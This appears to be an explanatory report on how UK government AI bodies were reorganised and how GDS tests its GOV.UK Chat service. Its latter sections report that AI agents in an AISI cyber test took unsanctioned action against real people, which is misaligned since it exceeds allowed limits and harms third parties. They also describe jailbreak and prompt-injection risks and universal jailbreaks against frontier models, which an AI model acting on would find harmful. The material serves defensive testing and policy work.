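# The UK Government Digital Service and the government's AI units: the AI Security Institute, the Office for AI and the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit

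## The bodies and the reorganisations of 2024 and 2025

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which no longer exists, was responsible for most of the UK government's work on artificial intelligence from February 2023 until July 2026. The two bodies at the centre of that work are now in different departments, according to the government's July 2026 fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the central body for digital public services, went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most advanced AI models for serious risks, went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.

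For the two years before that, GDS and AISI shared a secretary of state and a permanent secretary, the civil servant who runs a department. Four smaller units worked alongside them at various times. None of the six kept the same name, remit and home department throughout 2024 and 2025.

### What each body did, and what it could require

GDS builds and runs the digital services that government departments share. It launched GOV.UK, the government's single website, in 2012. Later products include GOV.UK One Login, which gives people one account for many services, and Notify, which departments use to send messages to the public. GDS was part of the Cabinet Office until 2024.

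In 2021 the government gave digital and data policy to a separate unit, the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO). Ministers had announced the post of chief digital and information officer for the whole of central government in 2019 but twice failed to fill it, according to Trendall (2025), in *Government scraps cross-department chief digital officer role*. They then appointed Joanna Davinson, the Home Office's technology leader, to lead the CDDO, with many of the same duties.

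Government could compel departments in this field through standards and control over money, and the body formed when GDS and CDDO merged in January 2025 held both. The annex to DSIT's *A blueprint for modern digital government* (2025) included in its remit spend controls, which are central checks on departments' digital spending, and the standards that digital teams "must meet". Among these was the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the form in which public bodies publish what algorithmic tools they use. The annex lists no power to make a department adopt an AI tool.

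The Incubator for AI (i.AI) builds AI tools for government. It had no power over other departments, so its influence depended on whether they wanted what it made. For example, the Ministry of Justice adapted Minute, an i.AI tool that transcribes and summarises meetings, into its own version for probation officers. Note-taking time there has since halved, according to Civil Service World's *Not just a policy department*, an interview with DSIT's senior officials.

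The Office for AI was the government's AI policy unit. Under the policy set out in a March 2023 white paper, existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office and the Competition and Markets Authority, were to apply five common principles to AI in their own fields, while a central team looked for gaps and overlaps. The regulators therefore held the legal powers, and the centre could coordinate and advise.

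The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), founded in 2018, worked on the responsible use of data and AI in government and business. It developed tools, guidance and techniques for organisations to use voluntarily. In February 2024 it became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA).

AISI grew out of DSIT's Frontier AI Taskforce, where "frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The institute tests leading models before and after release, studies how to make them safer, and informs ministers and allied governments of its findings. It is much larger than the RTA ever was. The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, and it has priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing capacity. By DSIT's last annual report, it had tested more than 30 advanced models, relying on access agreements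 with the developers. Binding requirements on developers were still at the "early thinking" stage when Donelan (2024), then the secretary of state, described the government's plans to Parliament.

### February 2024: two names disappear

Michelle Donelan ended the Office for AI as a separate brand on 6 February 2024, in a statement accompanying the government's response to the consultation on its white paper. She said AI had become central to the wider work of DSIT and of government, so a separate label no longer fitted. The office's work continued in a new AI policy directorate, and Donelan promised to strengthen both the directorate and AISI. Another new team would monitor AI risks across sectors, and regulators would receive £10 million to build their expertise.

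The CDEI took its new name on the same day. DSIT's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024) said the name would "more accurately reflect its mission", which was to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. The unit kept the same remit, and the Office for AI's work stayed inside DSIT. The main loss was that outsiders could no longer find the government's AI policy team or its data ethics body by name.

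### July 2024: the digital units leave the Cabinet Office

On 8 July 2024, days after Labour took office, DSIT announced that GDS, CDDO and i.AI would move to it from the Cabinet Office. The aim was to put the digital transformation of public services under one department, which would act as "partner and standard bearer" for the others. Peter Kyle, the new secretary of state, argued that Britain would not get the full benefit of technology unless government led by example.

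The transfer took about a year. Civil Service World reports that it moved 1,226 staff, finished in the summer of 2025 and raised DSIT's headcount by more than half. The National Audit Office's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025) shows the core department growing only from 2,576 to 2,974 full-time staff in 2024–25, which is consistent with the transfer being unfinished at the end of that year.

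DSIT had mostly written policy and paid for research, but after the move it also ran live services such as emergency alerts. Emran Mian, who became permanent secretary in July 2025, told Civil Service World that he could not honestly say the integration had gone "100% smoothly". Christine Bellamy, one of the two directors general in GDS (the rank just below permanent secretary), said that at first it had felt like two departments, one operational and one policy. She also cited the digital driving licence as an example of the merger's value, saying GDS would never have completed it alone because it lacked the policy background.

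### January 2025: one Government Digital Service

The three units had changed departments but remained separate organisations. On 21 January 2025, the blueprint combined GDS, CDDO, i.AI, the Geospatial Commission (the government's unit for location data) and parts of the RTA into one body, which kept the GDS name. The Government Digital Service's *Same name, new ambitions* (2025) explains that staff had considered many alternatives and chose the name with an established reputation.

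DSIT drew its reasons from a review of digital government that it published alongside the blueprint. The review found that services were split between organisations, so the parents of a child who qualifies for free school meals might have to complete up to 15 separate applications. It also estimated unrealised savings and productivity gains at £45 billion or more a year. By reuniting GDS and CDDO, DSIT aimed to reduce duplication and give departments a single point of contact.

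Under the blueprint, the new GDS would continue i.AI's prototyping of tools, set up an external advisory panel on responsible AI, provide expert advice, and offer a service to test models and products rigorously before release. The testing service gave GDS, rather than AISI, the job of checking the government's own AI products.

Under the same document, other departments and public bodies would "continue to deliver the majority of AI solutions" and to employ most digital specialists. GDS would consolidate its guidance and loosen spending controls for organisations that had earned more autonomy. It would support local government and the NHS first, and the rest of the public sector later. In its own announcement, GDS said that to succeed it would have to "acquire new mandates for reform", which suggests that it did not yet have them in January 2025.

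The new organisation also started short of senior leaders. Computer Weekly reported several departures around the time of the merger, including those of the government's chief digital officer, Mike Potter, CDDO's chief strategy officer, Gina Gill, and the head of i.AI, Laura Gilbert. Davinson came out of retirement to lead the organisation on a nine-month contract.

### The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in three parts

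Only "parts" of the RTA went into GDS because DSIT was dividing the unit by audience. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), published on 22 January as the last post on its blog, gave the destinations:

- Work for the public sector joined GDS, next to CDDO's former data ethics team. It covered responsible use of AI and data, algorithmic transparency, and privacy-enhancing technologies.
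- Work for the wider economy joined the new AI Opportunities Unit in DSIT. This was the Manchester Prize, a government prize for AI innovation, and AI assurance, meaning the ways of measuring, checking and communicating whether an AI system works as intended and can be trusted.
- The team that researched public attitudes joined DSIT's Digital Inclusion team.

The argument for the split was that specialists in ethics and assurance do more good close to the people driving adoption. This is plausible, since a department writing an AI policy would now find the transparency experts in the same organisation as the standards and the spending checks. But the split also left the experts in assuring AI systems, the advisers to public bodies on using them, and the research on public attitudes in three different parts of DSIT.

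In October 2025, Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, answered three written parliamentary questions on the subject. Murray (2025), in *Innovation*, repeated the January list of where the functions had gone. Murray (2025), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, said that the 2024 renaming had not changed the remit, although the functions had evolved between 2018 and the split.

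Both answers date from 20 October. The third came a day later and is hard to reconcile with them. The question was about staff numbers at each grade before and after the split. Murray (2025) gave only a total for the RTA, about 32.9 full-time equivalents at the end of the 2023–24 financial year, and no figure for its successors. According to this answer, there was "no direct equivalence" between the RTA's functions and what GDS now did, and the functions had gone to "other DSIT policy teams". Yet according to the previous day's answer, the public-sector work had joined GDS. The third answer may mean that no single GDS team matched the old unit, so there was nothing to count. Even on that reading, nobody outside government can tell whether more or fewer people worked on responsible AI in the public sector after January 2025 than before.

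### February 2025: from safety to security

AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when Kyle announced its new name at the Munich Security Conference. Ministers presented the change as a clarification. "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on": the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

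The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work jointly with the Home Office. Kyle (2025), in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, reported that the institute had been instructed to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The government now stated outright that AISI would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

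Critics read the change as a retreat. Meyer (2025) covered it for the business press under the headline *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI in society, told UKAuthority that the government seemed to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". The timing supported that reading, since ministers had just declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration.

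The evidence favours the ministers on the most serious risks. Kyle warned in his letter that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and AISI's published research areas still include alignment (whether systems behave as intended) and the control of systems that do not. By Meyer's own account, the institute was originally meant to deal with weapons and loss of human control, and its later work stayed close to that purpose.

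The exclusion of bias matters more for public services. A council that uses AI to help sort housing applications has more reason to worry about unfair treatment than about pathogens, and AISI would not examine unfair treatment. Kyle told Parliament that DSIT handled such questions elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant scheme, and through its work on AI assurance. The assurance work had moved about a month earlier to the AI Opportunities Unit, whose remit was the wider economy.

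### June 2025: cyber security joins GDS

In the last transfer of the period, on 3 June 2025, the prime minister moved responsibility for the cyber security of government and the public sector from the Cabinet Office to GDS, within DSIT, with immediate effect (Starmer, 2025, *Machinery of Government*). His reason was that putting this expertise into GDS would strengthen the resilience of public-sector technology and the policy on it.

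GDS already provided some shared security services, such as scanning for weaknesses in public-sector websites. It was now responsible for government cyber security policy as well, and in January 2026 DSIT followed with a £210 million cyber action plan for government. The change affected AI indirectly, because GDS was encouraging departments to adopt AI and was now also responsible for the security of the systems they would run it on. Cyber security policy for the rest of the country stayed with another part of DSIT.

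### Who did what by late 2025

By the autumn of 2025 DSIT had a group for artificial intelligence and a separate group for GDS. The National Audit Office's chart of the department, updated that August, shows the director general for AI as responsible for both AI opportunities, the unit that promoted AI in the economy, and AISI, which looked for its dangers. Oliver Ilott was appointed to the post on an interim basis the same month. He had been a founding director of AISI, according to the UK government's *Ollie Ilott* profile.

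That post did not cover GDS. According to DSIT's annual report (2026), GDS had two directors general of its own during 2025–26, one for products and one for the design of the digital centre. Emily Middleton held the second post. Her title has since changed, and the UK government's *Emily Middleton* profile lists the public sector's adoption of AI among her duties. Davinson, the chief digital officer above them, left in September 2025, and Murray told MPs that there would be no successor. Mian took over direct oversight of GDS.

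The reporting lines of AISI and GDS therefore met only at the permanent secretary, and below that level cooperation depended on colleagues choosing to work together. The directors general did sit together on the senior leadership team, which took the department's main cross-cutting decisions. Of its 15 meetings between July 2025 and March 2026, Middleton attended 12, Bellamy eight and Ilott seven. The attendance figures do not show how often the team discussed AI in public services.

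AI regulation is the hardest responsibility to place in the National Audit Office's chart. The chart does not show the AI policy directorate of February 2024 or list AI regulation among any group's duties. The nearest entries are "digital and data policy" in one group and "technologies and innovative regulation" in another, both outside the AI group.

| Area of work | Where it sat in DSIT, late 2025 | Senior official | Main means of influence |
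|---|---|---|---|
| AI adoption in government | GDS, including i.AI and the RTA's former public-sector work | GDS's own directors general, under the permanent secretary | Standards, spending controls, shared tools and advice |
| AI adoption in the economy | AI Opportunities Unit, including AI assurance and the Manchester Prize | Director general for AI | Policy, assurance work and prizes |
| AI policy and regulation | An AI policy directorate from February 2024; no group listed AI regulation by name in August 2025 | Not named in the department's published structure | Principles that existing regulators apply in their own fields |
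| Testing of frontier models | AISI | Director general for AI | Access agreements with developers, published research, advice to ministers |

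## How shared guidance on AI in government is made and maintained

Departments get most of their guidance on using AI from GDS. Some of it came from the units that merged into GDS in January 2025, and GDS has written the rest since. Most of it is advisory. The main exception is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which became compulsory for central government in February 2024, though departments took almost two years to comply.

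### From the Generative AI Framework to the AI Playbook

The government first issued short guidance on generative AI to civil servants in June 2023. On 18 January 2024 it published a much fuller document, the *Generative AI Framework for HMG* (His Majesty's Government), which dealt mainly with large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. In his foreword, David Knott, the government's chief technology officer, called the framework "necessarily incomplete and dynamic" because good practice in many areas did not yet exist.

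It lasted just over a year. On 10 February 2025 GDS replaced it with the UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025), which also covers older kinds of AI such as computer vision and speech recognition. The ten principles carried over almost unchanged. Under them, public servants should:

1. know what AI is and where its limits lie
2. use it lawfully, ethically and responsibly
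3. use it securely
4. keep meaningful human control at the right stages
5. manage the whole life cycle of a system, including closing it down
6. choose the right tool, which may not be AI
7. be open and work with others
8. involve commercial colleagues from the start
9. have the necessary skills
10. follow their own organisation's policies and have assurance in place

These are too general to settle many decisions, and the useful detail is in the later checklists. Deniston and Malik, in *An "AI Playbook for the UK Government" has been released*, a commentary for the law firm Bird & Bird, noted that about half the Playbook concerns safe and responsible use, but doubted that one playbook could suit public bodies so different in size, funding and skills. That doubt seems fair, because the recommended AI governance board and inventory of AI systems are realistic for a large tax authority but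 a lot to ask of a small agency, although the Playbook lets small organisations do without an ethics committee.

More than 50 experts from GDS and the rest of DSIT worked on the Playbook, and more than 20 departments and public bodies contributed, according to the Government Digital Service's *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025). The Playbook's acknowledgements also list Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, along with academic bodies such as the Alan Turing Institute. They list the RTA and the Government Office for Science under DSIT, and i.AI and the Number 10 data science team under the Cabinet Office. Some of these entries were out of date on the day of publication, since i.AI had left the Cabinet Office the previous July and the RTA had closed in January. The most likely reason is that much of the work dates from 2024, as teams submitted the case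 studies in the appendix that spring.

AISI is not named in the acknowledgements or anywhere else in the text. The acknowledgements in the 2024 framework list DSIT only as a whole, so AISI staff may have helped with either document under the department's name, but neither document shows that they did.

The Playbook covers frontier AI only briefly. It discusses how attackers might tamper with the public data that developers use to train frontier models, and it links to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* under further resources. It doesn't cover chemical or biological weapons, or models evading human control. This is reasonable for a department that is only a customer, because it can do little about such dangers.

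AISI's absence is harder to justify on prompt injection, in which someone writes text that makes a language model ignore its instructions. GDS advises teams to choose a model that resists these attacks better than others, but does not tell them which models do. AISI tests how well the safeguards on leading models work, so it was an obvious organisation to consult.

### What departments must disclose

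CDDO and the CDEI, which later became the RTA, developed the ATRS together, according to *UK CDDO, CDEI create Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, a notice from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They published a first version in November 2021 and piloted it in 2022 with police forces, regulators and central departments. The pilots produced six records, according to the OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public-sector innovation. In March 2024 the two units opened a searchable repository on GOV.UK (Responsible Tech Adoption Unit, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, 2024). Their ATRS teams merged into one team in GDS at the start of 2025.

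The government made the standard compulsory on 6 February 2024, but published the detailed rules only in December, in its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). They apply to all government departments, and to arm's-length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers) that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. The government only recommends the standard to councils and the rest of the public sector, though some follow it. Camden Council, for example, has published a record of a tool that identifies tenants who are falling behind on rent.

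An organisation in scope must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. The requirement depends on how the tool is used, so the same software may need a record for one use but not another. A department that uses a program to turn handwriting into text needs no record if it is digitising an archive, but needs one if it is processing paper application forms, because the program may misread some people's handwriting and so harm their applications. No record is needed when a civil servant uses Microsoft Copilot to summarise a meeting.

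Each record has two tiers. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an entry in a collection on public algorithms from Colombia's Universidad de los Andes, describes them as a plain-language summary for the public and fuller detail for experts. The detail covers the tool's role in a decision, human oversight, the technical specification and the risk assessments.

Departments may leave out sensitive material. The scope policy tells them to imagine that someone had requested the full record under the Freedom of Information Act, and to publish whatever they would have released. They should publish nothing only in the rare cases where they could not even confirm that a tool exists. The policy also cautions against wide use of the exemption for commercial secrets, because firms selling to government should expect this much openness.

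### Slow publication

The compulsory standard produced very few records for most of 2024. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported a total of 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. That implies there were about six records a year earlier, the same number as the pilots had produced.

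In November 2024, the Guardian drew attention to the delay. Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state, conceded to the newspaper that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough" the need to be transparent about algorithms. *How is AI being used in UK government*, an account of the episode by the law firm Burges Salmon, also quotes the department's reply that the standard was now mandatory and more records would appear shortly. Before the end of the year, a UK Government press release announced 14 records, several of them for chatbots.

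Elena Hess-Rheingans, the data ethics lead at GDS, explained in the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* that ministers and senior officials had agreed to the mandate, but that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit their ATRS records". Her team had to draw up a plan for winning departments' cooperation. The late arrival of the scope policy probably made this harder.

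Departments also face little penalty for failing to publish ATRS records. GDS has made the ATRS one of the commitments it considers when departments seek approval for digital spending. Under the UK Government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), teams with high-risk projects must explain how they are meeting the commitment, but answering "no" does not lead to automatic rejection. A department that fails to publish therefore has to give reasons but may still have its spending approved.

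The total did rise. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI and digital government, told MPs that it had passed 70, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), a page on a website that republishes parliamentary business. It had reached 125 by April 2026, the latest published count, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. One official figure does not fit this rise. Ian Murray put the total at "over 36", about half of Clark's figure four months earlier, in an answer of 28 November 2025 that Parallel Parliament lists under the same title. His statement is literally true, but it looks like an old briefing line that nobody had updated.

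At the end of 2025, GDS also met a target for departments to publish records for every in-scope tool they had identified as of March that year. The target excluded arm's-length bodies such as the prison and probation service and HM Land Registry. It also excluded any tool identified after March 2025, and it relied on departments to find their own tools. The UK Government's *Working in the open*, part of its roadmap for digital government, therefore overstates the result by presenting it as "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms.

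In September 2026 the Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* described the public sector's adoption of AI as opaque and unaccountable. The digital rights group wants binding rules based on human rights, and Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs wrote forewords to its report. More ATRS records would address the complaint about opacity but would do less about accountability, since a published record does not give anyone the power to stop a bad system.

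### What GDS added after the merger

GDS's published timeline lists three additions to the guidance in the Playbook and the ATRS since GDS took over the RTA's public-sector work. The AI Knowledge Hub, a website opened in May 2025, brings together guidance, tools and examples from across government. In January 2026 GDS published the Data and AI Ethics Framework, a new version of the Data Ethics Framework that helps teams check a project against legal requirements and good ethical practice. It planned an interactive edition for April 2026.

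The third addition is the Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which the January 2025 blueprint had promised. GDS invited applications in July 2025, and the panel first met in March 2026. Its chair, Jeni Tennison, runs Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have a say over data. She described the panel's early work in GDS's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026). The panel is a pilot, and is trying out advice to individual projects, ministers and the GDS team that promotes responsible AI. It has advised the developers of Gov Voice, a reusable AI service for departments, and also programmes exploring AI tutors for school pupils.

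Tennison wrote that the panel "is not a governance body and cannot provide assurance" about whether public bodies are acting responsibly, and that its members do not have deep expertise in every subject. A department can therefore take the panel's advice but cannot cite that advice as approval of its system. The panel will publish an independent report at the end of its first term.

### Assurance guidance for business

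When DSIT split the RTA, the guidance on how to check an AI system went to the AI Opportunities Unit. The main documents are *Introduction to AI assurance* and the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*. The introduction is written for private companies and explains methods such as bias audits, impact assessments and formal verification. The portfolio is a collection of real examples that the RTA began with the trade body techUK. DSIT was also developing AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment tool for companies, and planned to build it into government procurement.

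All of this is voluntary, and most of it addresses business. Yet the Playbook recommends both published documents to public servants for evaluating their own systems. GDS therefore owns the guidance on what a department ought to do, but the department has to get its methods for checking whether a system works from material that another unit maintained mainly for businesses. The two lines of work have remained separate. The government set up an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium with BCS, the professional body for IT, in June 2026 to build trust in AI and help the economy grow, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026).

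### An example: a chatbot for the public

Suppose that a department wants to put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about a grant, using a language model from a commercial supplier. These are the main documents that apply:

| Step | Document | Owner | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the use | AI Playbook; Data and AI Ethics Framework | GDS | No |
| Choosing the use | Data protection impact assessment | The department, under the Information Commissioner's rules | Yes, if the chatbot handles personal data |
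| Buying | Digital spending controls | GDS | Yes, above £100,000 |
| Buying | "Buying AI" section of the Playbook | GDS, with the Government Commercial Function | No, though procurement law is |
| Testing | Secure by Design principles; Service Standard | GDS | Yes |
| Testing | *Introduction to AI assurance*; *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* | AI Opportunities Unit, from January 2025 | No |
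| Publishing a record | ATRS | GDS | Yes, from the pilot stage |
| Monitoring | AI Playbook | GDS | No |

In the Playbook, GDS advises against putting such chatbots on public websites unless the risk of prompt injection is acceptable for the particular use. It rates the likelihood of an attack as high, and gives the example of a user who wants to pay a bill and ends up on a fraudulent payment site. Filters and careful instructions reduce the risk but cannot remove it, because a language model cannot reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from a user's text. GDS considers a chatbot with a narrow function or a limited number of users much safer. The department should also limit the chatbot to explaining the grant, because letting it decide who qualifies would come close to the fully automated decisions that GDS tells public bodies to avoid.

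When it buys the system, the department must put the spending through its assurance process if the cost exceeds £100,000 for a system the public uses, or £1 million for one the public does not use. This is also the time to think about the transparency record, since the supplier holds much of the technical information. The scope policy advises public bodies to make their expectations clear in the invitation to tender.

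The guidance is least detailed on testing. The chatbot must meet the government's security principles before launch. The Playbook recommends checking accuracy by measuring performance, trying rare and extreme cases, and having people deliberately attack the system, but it sets no pass mark. Tennison's panel has seen that this is hard in practice, especially when a public body has no set of questions with known good answers to test against. GDS had similar trouble with its own chatbot, GOV.UK Chat.

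The department's duty to publish an ATRS record begins when the chatbot reaches its pilot stage. The department should also label the chatbot's answers as automated. An identical chatbot for the department's own staff would need no record.

The Playbook recommends that after launch the department log the questions people ask, look for signs of attack, give users a way to report bad answers, and be able to go back to an earlier version. If the department retires the chatbot, it should update the ATRS record. The department remains responsible throughout for what the chatbot tells people, whoever built it. GDS cites a Canadian case in which the owner of a website had to pay for its chatbot's bad advice.

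### Keeping the guidance up to date

GDS maintains the Playbook, the ATRS, the ethics framework and the Knowledge Hub, and runs the advisory panel. It has done this work from within DCMS since July 2026, and its Responsible Data and AI Team is the contact. The assurance guides belonged to the AI Opportunities Unit when DSIT closed.

GDS has maintained the ATRS best. In May 2025 it issued a fourth version of the template, which has clearer questions and is better suited to ready-made language models. It has since reviewed the standard with CEIMIA, an AI centre in Montreal, and *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government is considering the recommendations for a future update.

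The Playbook has been less well maintained, despite a promise of regular updates at its launch. GDS planned to revise the section on buying AI in April 2026, but the published text still describes the Procurement Act 2023 as due to take effect in 2025. Its account of data protection law is also out of date. It states that Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, "currently prohibits" fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Since 5 February 2026, a new Article 22C has set out safeguards for such decisions (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). People have the right to be told about the decision, make representations, have a human intervene and contest the result.

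Huq also points out that these new safeguards do not apply where an official is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influences the outcome. The Playbook recommends such involvement for important decisions, but does not mention that the safeguards will usually not apply when a department follows this advice.

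## What the AI Security Institute contributes to government's own AI services

AISI has helped GDS test and strengthen GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers the public's questions from government guidance. This is the clearest published case of the institute working on a government service. Its other, more general contributions are training for civil servants, free testing software, a study of productivity at work, and findings on how well commercial models resist misuse.

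### Testing a model and testing a service

AISI mostly tests models. Its evaluations "aim to measure the capabilities of AI systems that may pose risks", according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Staff set a model tasks such as finding flaws in software or writing a laboratory protocol, and often compare the results with those of human experts. They also pose as attackers and measure how long it takes to get the model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse.

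A Government Digital Service (GDS) team tests a whole service, which includes the model, its instructions, the documents it draws on, the filters and the screen the user sees. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives six criteria for judging the chatbot. Answers should stick to GOV.UK content, address the question, be accurate and include everything necessary. The service should also perform consistently and avoid output that would embarrass the government.

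A model can pass one kind of test and fail the other. For example, it might refuse every request for help with a weapon but give a parent the wrong rules on childcare support.

| Question | AISI's model tests | GDS's service tests |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model help someone do serious harm? | Yes, this is their main purpose | No, because the service blocks most such requests before the model's abilities show |
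| How hard is it to get past the safeguards? | For the model and its developer's protections | For the whole service, against the attacks that testers and users try |
| Are answers about tax or benefits correct? | No | Yes |
| Do answers serve different groups equally well? | No, AISI does not deal with bias | Not one of the six criteria |

GDS can still use AISI's results to judge how far to rely on a model's own refusals, and so how much filtering to add. It can also tell AISI what members of the public try, which laboratory tests cannot show.

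Neither body clearly covers fairness. The pilot results that GDS published in March 2026 do not compare accuracy between groups of users, such as fluent and less fluent writers of English. Chat makes no decisions about anyone, so the stakes are lower than for a tool that ranks benefit claims. But a person who gets a worse answer may still miss out on support.

### How GOV.UK Chat works

GDS built the first prototype in July 2023 to help people find answers among more than 700,000 pages on GOV.UK. It then invited 1,000 people to a private trial, according to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, but accuracy fell short of the standard GDS expects of GOV.UK.

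In November 2024 GDS began a larger pilot on selected business pages, using OpenAI's GPT-4o models. The Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes the method, retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. GDS later switched to Anthropic's Claude models. Its ATRS record for the service, the Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, and its engineers' account describe how the 2025 version handled a question:

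1. The software looks for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds any.
2. A language model classifies the question, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or something GOV.UK can answer. Harmful questions go no further.
3. The software searches about 100,000 pages, which GDS has split into some 700,000 passages, for those closest in meaning to the question.
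4. The model writes an answer, under instructions to use only those passages.
5. A language model checks the draft for tone, quality and any advice it should not give, and blocks drafts that fail.
6. The user sees the answer with links to the source pages.

### The risk of manipulation, and AISI's help

Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to get a chatbot to break its rules. GDS acknowledged in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that this had already worked on Chat in internal tests. It thought ordinary users were very unlikely to see harmful output, because people would have to provoke it deliberately.

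GDS described three safeguards in that November 2024 post. It had strengthened the filters that detect and block inappropriate content, and its staff would monitor the system throughout the pilot. It was also working with specialists from i.AI and AISI to follow best practice and keep ahead of common attacks. GDS credited AISI in particular with helping it balance usefulness and safety. This is difficult because a filter strict enough to stop almost every attack would probably also refuse many honest questions.

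AISI had a more specific role by the second pilot, in autumn 2025. According to the ATRS record, GDS carried out jailbreaking assessments with the institute and tested the same defences in a separate IT security check. Both exercises found the system resilient overall, but came with a warning that nobody could guarantee every attempt would fail. GDS also lists AISI among the attack-testing teams it consulted on the filters. The institute then took part in safety checks before the public release, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

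AISI tested this service, but only for resistance to misuse. According to GDS, content designers and subject experts, including some from HMRC, the tax authority, checked whether answers were right. GDS also used automated tests in which one language model marks another's output.

### What the pilots found

| Stage | Users | Questions | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini |
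| App pilot, four weeks in autumn 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| App release, 26 March to 14 May 2026 | More than 7,800 | More than 15,000 | Claude |

The Government Digital Service (GDS) published the main results in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). It counted 508 jailbreak attempts by users across the two pilots, roughly one for every 50 questions, and reports that its filters stopped them all. This is encouraging, but GDS could count only the attempts it noticed, and few members of the public are as skilled as AISI's testers.

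GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors pass an answer only if it meets every requirement for published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers that failed were incomplete rather than false. But a missing condition in an answer about subjects such as tax and benefits can cost someone money. Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope, partly because it now asks users to clarify ambiguous ones.

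The satisfaction figures are weaker evidence. GDS reports that 73% of app users in a follow-up survey found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied. But it analysed only 45 survey responses in the app study, and the percentages match 33 and 29 people out of 45. Both figures are also close to the 2023 results, so they do not show that users became happier as accuracy improved.

The safeguards also slow down answers. An answer took 10.7 seconds on average, and users were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster ones. GDS could show the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, but it would first have to redesign some of its safeguards, because people would be reading text that the final filter had not checked.

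### Where the chatbot stands now

GDS officially launched Chat in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026, seven weeks after making it available there. The app had 563,000 registered users that month, who have to opt in to use the chatbot (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). Fewer than 2% of them had tried it by the launch, though GDS had not yet publicised it. GDS planned to start testing versions for the website later in 2026. In August, it still called Chat "experimental" in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026).

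GDS is also experimenting with AI agents, which would carry out tasks for users as well as answer their questions. Security researchers worry most about systems that combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted text and the power to act, according to *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, GovInsider's interview with Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser. Chat currently has only exposure to untrusted text, but an agent that completed a benefit claim for a signed-in user would have all three.

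AISI has had this problem itself. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. In *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), GDS set out its plans for agents and invited departments to join the experiments, but did not mention AISI.

### What a department buying a model should infer

Most departments will buy a commercial model without direct help from the AI Security Institute, but they can read its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a December 2025 summary of two years of tests. The chapter on safeguards is the most useful to a buyer.

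A department should assume that a determined attacker can get past a model's built-in protections. AISI found a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested. The department therefore needs its own filters, as GDS has for Chat. It should also avoid giving the model any data or powers whose misuse would be unacceptable.

The choice of supplier still makes a large difference. AISI compared how two leading systems, released six months apart, guarded against requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one system's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the other's. Basic, widely known attacks worked on some other recent systems.

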